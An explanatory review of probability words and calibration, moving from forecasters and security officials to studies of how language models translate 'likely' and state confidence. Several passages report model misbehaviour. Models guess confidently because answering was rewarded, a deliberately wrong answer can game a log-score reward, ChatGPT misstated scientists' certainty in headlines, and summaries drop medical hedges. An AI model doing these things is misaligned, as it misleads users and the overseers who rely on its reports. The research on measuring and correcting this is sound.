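Friedman and colleagues found that numeracy, education and thinking style hardly predicted who could make fine distinctions between probabilities. Forecasters were better at it if they were more accurate in general, had answered more questions, had worked in a team or had taken an hour of training in probability. The assumption that only "mathematicians" can use numbers well therefore seems wrong.

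These data still give the poets some support. Rounding to the official scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1 percent, a loss few readers would notice. According to the study's regression, an otherwise average forecaster who worked alone without training could reliably use only about three categories, while the average superforecaster could use 11. Three may be too low, since small losses are hard to detect for people who made few forecasts. But rounding also slightly improved the typical score for ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities, so some of the precision in those forecasts was false.

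Using numbers may also affect the analyst's judgement. In experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that giving numerical estimates increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate participants. They also found that decision-makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared.

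The small loss on the official scale is also a best case, because it assumes that readers know the scale and use the midpoints. The typical reader in Mandel and Irwin's word-only group took "likely" to mean about 50 percent. If the forecaster believes 78 percent, that misunderstanding produces a loss of 0.28², or about 0.078, which is seven times the loss when the reader uses the midpoint.

Friedman and colleagues describe a case in which the gap may have been even larger. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. In 1977 the general who wrote the report still regretted leaving out the figure, though this account, like Kent's story, relies on memories from long after the event.

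The strongest objection to the study is that tournament questions are narrower than most intelligence questions. IARPA wrote each one precisely enough for a judge to settle, and people made their forecasts on average 76 days before the question closed. A minister is more likely to ask what a foreign leader wants, or what would happen if sanctions failed. Mandel and Barnes could score only two in five of the judgements in the Canadian reports, which suggests how much this difference matters. The forecasters were also volunteers, and none were assigned to use words instead of numbers.

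This reply limits how far the result applies, but it doesn't show that numbers are misleading on broader questions, where an analyst can still give a range. It is a stronger objection to single figures on questions that can never be settled, because nobody can check whether the precision was justified.

### Quick judgements by 2,000 officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 countries, using online surveys at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States between 2015 and 2023. Nearly three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other bodies. Officials estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on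 defence than the rest of the world combined, so Friedman could score the answers immediately.

The officials were very overconfident. Statements they called 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they called 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The next table compares them with the tournament forecasters and with 775 online workers who took one of the same surveys.

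| Stated probability | True: officials | True: tournament forecasters | True: online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Someone who answered "50 percent" to every question would have scored 0.250, which is better than 68 percent of the officials did. The statements they thought more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better by moving every answer closer to 50 percent.

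Officials also tended to believe whichever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some officials whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for such pairs should add up to no more than 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent. Friedman recommends that analysts consider several possibilities together instead of judging a single one.

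Some officials answered with terms such as "likely" instead of percentages, and they were overconfident too. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. The overconfidence therefore did not come from using numbers, though the earlier experiments suggest that using numbers can make it worse.

A short warning about overconfidence improved officials' estimates. Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Even with the warning, they did worse on average than someone who always answered "50 percent". Each official took only one survey, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts.

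The officials answered quickly, often on subjects outside their own work. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated their overconfidence, because almost anyone looks overconfident on a quiz about surprising facts. But they were even more overconfident in a smaller set of real forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The Canadian analysts erred in the opposite direction, probably because they worked under very different conditions. They wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had a manager review their forecasts. Their caution doesn't seem typical of all intelligence work. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

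A correction that helps one group can therefore harm another. The Canadian adjustment would change the officials' "90 percent" to 100 percent. Only 57 percent of those statements were true, so their expected penalty would rise from about 0.35 to 0.43. Friedman's advice to treat a probable outcome as closer to 60 percent than to 90 would make the Canadian forecasts worse. An agency needs a scored record of its own judgements to know which correction to apply, but US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting one because they feared it would expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group Friedman surveyed told him this kind of feedback was new to them.

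## Tests of how language models understand probability words

Language models learn words such as "likely" from text written by people who disagree about what those words mean. A model might use the average human meaning, one of several competing meanings, or no stable meaning. Researchers can test this as they do with people, by asking what percentage a word conveys, and they can ask a model the same question many times.

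### A percentage for each word

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral-7B to large commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received every expression ten times and had to answer with a single whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because some models in early trials had treated higher numbers as less probable.

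The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as the human averages compiled by Mosteller and Youtz, and almost all the models agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated most of the other expressions higher than people had. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. The models also disagreed most about this word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted numbers to words using models' actual accuracy, and likewise found that models attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do.

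The size of that gap depends on which study is used for comparison. An answer of 51 percent is high compared with Mosteller and Youtz's average, but it is close to 50 percent, the most common answer for "possible" or "possibly" in the surveys by Spedden and Ryan and by Wark.

The shift was smaller for other words. Petridis and colleagues added up the averages for pairs of opposites, which would total 100 if both words were equally far from 50 percent. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" total 85, because people place "unlikely" further from 50 percent. The models' averages total almost 96, so the models rated each word roughly 5 points higher on average. For "very likely" and "very unlikely" the shift was little more than 1 point each. The models are therefore closer than people are to Directive 203, whose ranges are symmetrical around 50 percent.

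It is less clear whether the shift is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones. The average difference was 2.1 points, but the median was 0.9, so a few models account for much of it. If there were no real difference, a result like this would turn up 5 to 7 percent of the time, depending on the test. The difference was not statistically significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, though they sound more certain in their abstract.

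They warn that the upward shift could falsely reassure people. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may infer a lower risk than the model would assign to that word. But a 5-point shift is small compared with the disagreement among human readers. The warning also assumes that a model chooses its words according to the same values it gives when asked to translate them into numbers.

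### Adding an explanation

In a second version of the test, the models had to give a number and a reason of three or four sentences. For most words, each model's ten answers became more alike, but different models' answers moved further apart. Suppose two models each answer anywhere from 60 to 80 percent for "probable" when giving only a number. When they must also give a reason, one might answer 62 every time and the other 78. Petridis and colleagues give no overall figure for the increase in disagreement between models. Some of the smaller models, including Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, also seemed to move further from the human averages for "possible" and "probable".

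Some explanations contained plain mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes put "impossible" near zero, sometimes at 50 percent because it had no context, and once at 90 percent. In one trial, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Several large models, including GPT-5.4, gave less consistent probabilities for "possible" when they had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining led the models to interpret an ambiguous word in different ways, but they did not test whether the answers fell into two groups.

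Because the prompt listed the number before the reason, a model would normally have generated the number first unless it worked through the question beforehand. The reason may therefore often have been a justification after the fact. The experiment shows the effect of asking for a reason, but not whether careful reasoning would bring the models' numbers closer together.

### From number to word and back

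The third test was a round trip from number to phrase and back. Petridis and colleagues gave a model a random number, such as 83, and asked for a word or short phrase that described this probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number the phrase represented. If the phrase was "very likely" and the second number was 88, the error was 5 points. They ran 150 round trips for each model.

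Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited number of phrases. If its answers include only *k* different numbers, it minimizes its average error by dividing the scale into *k* equal bands and answering with the midpoint of the band that contains the correct number. Each band is 100/*k* points wide, and a random number in it is on average a quarter of that width from the midpoint, so the smallest possible average error is 25/*k* points. A model that always answers 50 has *k* = 1 and an average error of 25 points.

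| Model | Different numbers in its answers | Smallest possible error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

GPT-5.5 did about as well as the official American scale in Directive 203 allows. Converting random probabilities to the directive's terms, and then converting each term back to the midpoint of its range, gives an average error of about 4.7 percentage points.

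Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4-nano did worse than if they had always answered 50. To test whether each model's answers were better than chance, Petridis and colleagues shuffled them among the original numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled answers were at least as close to those numbers as the real ones. Only Mistral-7B was indistinguishable from chance however strictly they applied the test, and Llama3-8B was borderline. Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4-nano retained some information about the original numbers but made very large errors. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma4 26B, for instance, had an error of 7.6 points, so the failures are mainly a reason for caution about small models.

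A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that called an 80 percent chance "unlikely", and then translated "unlikely" back as 80 percent, would have zero error but would mislead readers.

### Reading another speaker's certainty

In real text, a probability word usually expresses somebody's judgement. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. They tested 14 expressions, at first in statements that nobody could check. Seven of the ten models matched the usual human answers better than the average person did, partly because the models' answers varied less. A model can score well by always giving the typical number, while individual people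 interpret the expressions differently.

Belem and colleagues then used general-knowledge statements, some true and some false. The number a model gives for Sonia's certainty should depend on her words, not on whether she is right. But the six best models gave numbers that were on average 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible" the difference reached 49.5 points. This result fits Heuer's description of verbal probabilities as "empty shells", since the models apparently used their own information about the statement to interpret the word. People showed a much smaller difference. In a follow-up with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements, by about 6 to 17 points.

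People also adjust probability words to fit what they know, which can be sensible when they want to know whether an event will happen. But Belem and colleagues asked what the speaker thought, and a summary should convey that too. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT write headlines for two passages in which scientists called their finding "probable". When the finding was that people are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. When the finding was that early vaccination increases the risk of autism, it mentioned only a "possible link". Toning down a false claim about vaccines may protect readers, but it misreports how sure the scientists in the passage were.

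The same distortion could mislead an overseer who uses one model to check a report by another. If the checking model has information that contradicts a statement in the report, it may underestimate how confidently the statement was made and so fail to flag a confident mistake. Belem and colleagues tested models available in 2024. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models but showed them words without a speaker or a statement, so their results don't show whether the distortion has shrunk.

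### Forecasts and medical notes

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models in the opposite direction, from numbers to words, in six settings that included floods, cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates, as if from a forecasting program, and the model had to choose one of the IPCC's seven main likelihood terms to describe them. A score from 0 to 1 measured how reliably a model chose stronger words for higher probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, chose the same word whenever it saw the same input, and was hardly affected by the setting. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. The setting changed the other models' choices, but not in a consistent direction.

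Compared with ranges from experts and the IPCC, GPT-5.4's words were off by about 8 points on average, but its errors went in both directions and almost cancelled out. Overall, all nine models leaned at least slightly towards words that were too strong. The translations Petridis and colleagues collected would suggest the opposite, because a model that takes "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than people do should also use the word for higher probabilities, and readers should then underestimate those probabilities. The two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they give little reason to think that a model's translations predict its choice of words.

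The models also had to describe how uncertain the estimates were, using seven phrases ranging from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". None scored above 0.40 on the main measure, and all of them relied on moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Including the centre and precision of the estimates in the prompt didn't help.

This result may overstate the models' weakness, because all the sets of estimates were fairly precise. For probabilities near 50 percent, their standard deviations ranged from less than 2 points to about 7. A person might reasonably call all of them "somewhat certain" too, and the study did not test people for comparison. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

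Doctors' notes are a harder test, because the model has to preserve uncertainty while rewriting the text. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians and rewrite them in plain language for patients. With ordinary instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and turned about two in five of the marked expressions into definite statements. "Possible pneumonia", which might call for another scan, could become "pneumonia", which might lead straight to treatment. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements did not fully prevent this.

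The shares are approximate because a program marked the expressions, and reviewers judged only 82 percent of a sample to be correctly marked. When Du and colleagues asked the models directly to classify such expressions, the models were moderately accurate, and their errors were mostly between neighbouring levels. A model can therefore classify "possible" roughly correctly and still omit it from a summary.

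### Translating a word and using it

The probability a model assigns to the word "likely" may also differ from its confidence when it calls its own answer likely. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined answers containing such expressions from 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Whenever a model used a phrase such as "I think", they generated more answers to the same question and counted how many did not contradict the first. They averaged the results for each phrase to measure the confidence behind it. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so high confidence by this measure does not guarantee accuracy.

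The phrases' values held up fairly well on new questions of the same kind but less well on other kinds. GPT-5's average error was 11 points on the same kind and 26 on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 8 to 12 points, but its phrases all had similar values, which leaves less room for error. Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently across question sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user who learned what a model's "probably" meant in one subject could not safely assume it meant the same in another.

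There is much less evidence for languages other than English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59 percent of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty in Japanese weakened the claim, while 80 percent in Mandarin and 42 percent in English strengthened it. These figures broadly match how human speakers use such expressions. They cover which expressions the model used, not the probabilities it assigned to them, so they can't show whether "likely" still conveys the same probability after translation.

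Differences in the meaning of probability words also matter when AI agents (models that carry out tasks in steps) work together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one agent may use another's stated confidence as evidence. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) calls it "interpretation variance" when agents draw different conclusions from the same result.

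Suppose one model estimates a 25 percent chance that a software update will fail and reports that failure is "unlikely". A second model, instructed to alert an engineer only if the risk is above 20 percent, takes the word to mean 15 percent and sends no alert. Both models use the word consistently, so asking either one again would not reveal the problem. Petridis and colleagues used the same model to choose the word and to translate it back into a number. Using a different model for the second step would measure how much information is lost between the two models.

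## Tests of whether language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A model can use "likely" to mean the same probability every time and still misjudge how often its answers are right. Researchers test for this much as weather services verify rain forecasts. They ask the model many questions with known answers, record its stated confidence in each reply, and count how many of the "90 percent" replies are correct.

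### How researchers collect and score confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with its answer. Researchers can also let the model hedge in words, then use a table to convert its phrases to numbers. Some instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In a method called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and look up the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word.

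Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 90 percent confidence every time. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. AI researchers also report the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten, and find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here all the answers fall into one group, so the error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30.

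If the model had said 60 percent every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its numbers would not have helped anyone find the 40 wrong answers. A measure called AUROC shows how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. AUROC is close to what meteorologists call resolution. It does not measure calibration, so halving all of a model's percentages would not change it.

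### Calibration and faithfulness

A model's wording can match its own uncertainty without matching its accuracy. Suppose a user asks who painted a portrait, and the model names the same wrong painter in 19 of 20 attempts. If it writes "almost certainly", the phrase accurately reflects how consistently the model gives that answer. Researchers call this match faithfulness. But the answer is wrong, and if the model is often wrong when it writes "almost certainly", its use of the phrase is badly calibrated.

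A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose it answers each of 50 questions the same way on every attempt and gets 45 right. On another 50, its answers change between attempts, and it gets 25 right. If it attaches "70 percent" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 answers are correct. But it is not faithful, because its stated confidence is the same whether or not its answers change between attempts.

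Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a faithfulness score proposed by other researchers. They estimate how certain a statement sounds, find the gap between that and the share of the model's repeated answers that don't contradict it, and subtract the gap from 1. If a statement sounds 85 percent certain and 60 percent of the repeated answers don't contradict it, the gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. To score a whole model, they average within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands. A model whose wording is unrelated to its uncertainty scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1.

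Researchers can measure faithfulness without knowing the right answers, so it is much easier to check than calibration. For the same reason, a high score is not evidence that the model is right.

### Asking the model for a number

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied language models trained with human feedback. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), its main result was that the confidence these models stated was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers internally. This was encouraging for users, who can ask for a number but usually can't see the internal probabilities. However, the result only compared the two measures, so the stated confidence could still be poorly calibrated.

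Recent results depend heavily on the questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Measuring confidence by agreement with three further answers worked much less well, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. One reason is that models repeat their mistakes. All three extra answers supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

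These AUROCs are imprecise because there were so few errors. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, the stated confidence in the same answers moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. A business that accepted only answers with stated confidence above 80 percent would have changed its decision on 4 to 9 percent of the answers.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found much worse results on harder questions. It tested the small model GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and 50 mathematics competition problems. On the science questions, agreement among answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). These differences were well within the margin of error, and no method was reliable enough to use alone to decide when the model should decline to answer.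 The model got almost none of the mathematics problems right. It gave a usable confidence figure for only 3 of them, and its average confidence was 92 percent.

Asking a model how confident it is is therefore reasonable for trivia, where the model mostly knows the answer or doesn't. It seems to work less well where the model can reach a wrong answer through plausible but mistaken reasoning. The two studies used different models and few questions, so question difficulty may not be the only reason their results differ.

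### How often leading models guess

A model can also say that it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures whether models do this by asking them factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that are not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

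Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives the rate as 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. At the start of November, the lowest rates listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the test, were 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+. Leading models therefore differ widely in how readily they guess. A model that knows more facts does not necessarily guess less, since GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it got right.

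People can easily misread these percentages, as they do the chance of rain, because they may not know what the percentage is a share of. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and has a rate of 59 percent. That rate is the share of the other 400 questions that it answers wrongly, which is 236 questions. If it declines to answer the remaining 164, 28 percent of its 836 answers are wrong.

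The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because a wrong answer counts the same whether the model stated it flatly or called it a wild guess. A model might correctly estimate that it has a 20 percent chance of being right and answer anyway, because its developers rewarded it for answering.

Artificial Analysis's main score for the test subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise refusals, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50 percent. If only correct answers counted, any guess would be worth making. But even under the better rule, the model's choice to answer or refuse shows only whether its confidence is above or below 50 percent. An overseer who needs to distinguish 60 percent from 95 percent still needs the model to state its confidence.

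### What a model's "likely" is worth

Most models express doubt in words unless someone asks for a number. Duan and colleagues tested whether those words help predict errors. They compiled a table of 115 phrases from four psychological studies and gave each the average value people had assigned to it, such as 0.46 for "possible", 0.66 for "likely" and 0.85 for "very likely". They told models to include phrases from the list in their answers, and averaged the values when an answer contained several. By this rule, Kent's "we believe it likely" would mean about 66 percent, almost the same as "likely" alone.

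The human values worked moderately well. They separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of a model and a question set. For GPT-4o on science exam questions, they beat two standard methods, one of which required several answers to each question. But on school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance, because its more confident wording went with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones.

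Duan and colleagues therefore developed VOCAL, a method that ignores what people mean by a phrase and fits its value to the model's record. If *c* is the average value of the phrases in an answer, the penalty for that answer is

−log *c* if the answer is right, and −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong.

VOCAL finds the values that minimize the average penalty. Suppose a model writes "likely", and no other phrase from the list, in 40 answers, and 22 of them are right. The total penalty is −22 log *c* − 18 log(1 − *c*), which is smallest when *c* is 22/40, or 0.55, the share of "likely" answers that were right. With the human value of 0.66, the total penalty would be about 28.5 instead of 27.5. The calculation is more complicated when answers contain several phrases, because the method has to estimate how much each one contributes.

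The values fitted to rare phrases are unreliable. If a model used "likely" only three times and was wrong each time, the best-fitting value would be zero. To reduce this problem, Duan and colleagues added a second penalty, which grows with the squared difference between the values of similar phrases. This pulls a rare phrase's value towards the values of phrases similar to it. But they measured similarity by the short sequences that two phrases share, not by meaning, so "likely" and "unlikely" could count as similar.

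The smoothing was evidently not enough. With 300 questions per set, the fitted value of GPT-4o's "likely" on science questions was 0.000. Eight other expressions, including "very likely" and "because", had a value of exactly 0.355, which suggests there were too few examples to tell them apart. GPT-3.5's "not completely confident" had a value of 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions. These values are too unstable to show what probability each expression conveys when a model uses it.

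VOCAL did better at finding errors. It raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the school mathematics problems from 0.41 to about 0.6. In five of six comparisons, it beat two other methods that need only one answer. It was roughly as good as methods that need several answers, though not on every question set. Its AUROCs in those six comparisons ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, so many wrong answers still ranked above right ones.

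Duan and colleagues also corrected the scores from VOCAL and six other methods to match the observed share of right answers. The average calibration error for GPT-4o fell to between 0.03 and 0.06 for all seven methods, including two that had started at 0.67. As with rain forecasts, a record of outcomes makes calibration easy to correct, but the correction doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

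A fitted table helps an overseer who monitors many answers by computer. If this model's "likely" has been right 55 percent of the time, the monitoring program can send every such answer to a human checker. The user doesn't see the table, so she takes "likely" to mean perhaps 70 percent and is misled as much as before. To help her, the developer would have to print the measured accuracy next to the word or train the model to choose a different word.

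### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards good attempts, making similar ones more likely. For reasoning problems, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error gets a reward no lower than an admission of ignorance.

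Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model first reasons about the problem and gives an answer, then analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the answer key and pays

1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong.

This is the usual reward minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*² on average. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.64 if the model states 80 percent, but 0.60 if it states 100 percent. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

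A reward for calibration alone would not have this second property. A model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, and Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods encourage this. Some proper scoring rules do so even when combined with a reward for correctness. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50 percent chance of being right, stated with 50 percent confidence, receives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

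The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on the same kind of question and on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: right answers | Six other sets: calibration error |
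|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model apparently expressed near certainty in every answer. It was wrong on 37 percent of the HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had always stated 100 percent confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50. Calibration error on HotpotQA still fell during this training, probably because the model got more answers right. On the other question sets, calibration error rose, consistent with earlier findings, cited in *Position* (2026), that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

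The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, without the new reward, reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty gave longer answers, averaging 249 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 92. Most of the improvement remained when it skipped the analysis.

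The gain in resolution was smaller. The model got 62.1 percent of its answers right, so it would have scored 0.235 by always stating 62.1 percent confidence. It scored 0.21, which is roughly 10 percent better.

Calibration was also much worse on unfamiliar questions, where the error was still 0.21. On some of these questions, the model gave contradictory answers in different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100 percent. The national security officials in Friedman's research made the same kind of error with pairs of opposing statements.

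In a second experiment, on mathematics, the Brier penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no loss of accuracy. One version of the model first learned from 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. It had the best calibration on other subjects, but its accuracy there was 43.8 percent, compared with 52.5 percent after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues suspect that the examples made the model lose other skills.

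### Matching hedges to repeated answers

Eikema and colleagues trained for faithfulness instead of calibration, so they needed no answer key. They created training examples from the model's own answers:

1. They asked the model a question and recorded its answer.
2. They split the answer into separate claims. They skipped this step in the experiments because nearly all the answers contained only one claim.
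3. They asked the same question several more times and calculated the share of answers that didn't contradict the claim.
4. They looked up that share in a table of phrases based on the meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, and had another model work the phrase into the claim. For example, a share between 55 and 70 percent became "likely".
5. They joined the hedged claims into a new answer.

They asked the model each of 5,654 questions ten times, then trained it to imitate the hedged answers. Afterwards it could hedge in a single attempt.

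The faithfulness of OLMo2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the original model to express its uncertainty had raised it only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of short factual questions. A version that predicted a number instead of choosing a phrase did slightly better, scoring 0.81.

The trained model's accuracy was 1.7, 3.3 and 0.4 percentage points lower than the original model's on the three sets. The gap was 3 to 7 points when the original model was asked to express uncertainty. Part of that larger gap may come from the marking, which accepted any reply that contained the right answer and so favoured longer replies.

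A more serious problem is that users could misread the hedges. The table translates any share up to 10 percent as "impossible" and the next band as "almost impossible". The questions were hard, and the trained model used one of these two phrases in more than half of its answers. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. The model was giving its best guess and reporting that it was unsure, but a user could easily read the reply as a claim that somebody had wrongly credited Elsley. "Perhaps Bryan Elsley, but I don't know" would express the same doubt without implying that. The faithfulness score doesn't detect this problem because it uses only the number assigned to each phrase.

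Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. If the model names the same wrong director every time, the training teaches it to write "certain".

### What trained confidence tracks

Training with an answer key penalises confident errors directly, so it might solve this problem. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) examined what models learn from such training by teaching ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics not in the training set.

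The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 with training. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the models stated their confidence in text before training, whereas Yax and colleagues read it from the models' internal activity afterwards.

They then compared the trained confidence with consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it always picks the same one. For example, a model might give 97 percent of its probability to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy on that question would be 1 percent, but its consistency would be about 0.88.

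In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, confidence followed consistency more closely, with correlations of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The same change occurred when Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tended to follow consistency.

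Consistency is often a good guide to accuracy, because a competent model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. It fails when the model makes the same error every time. On many medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose a wrong option, so its real accuracy was close to zero. Its trained confidence on these questions was far too high, and the model never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the rate expected from random guessing.

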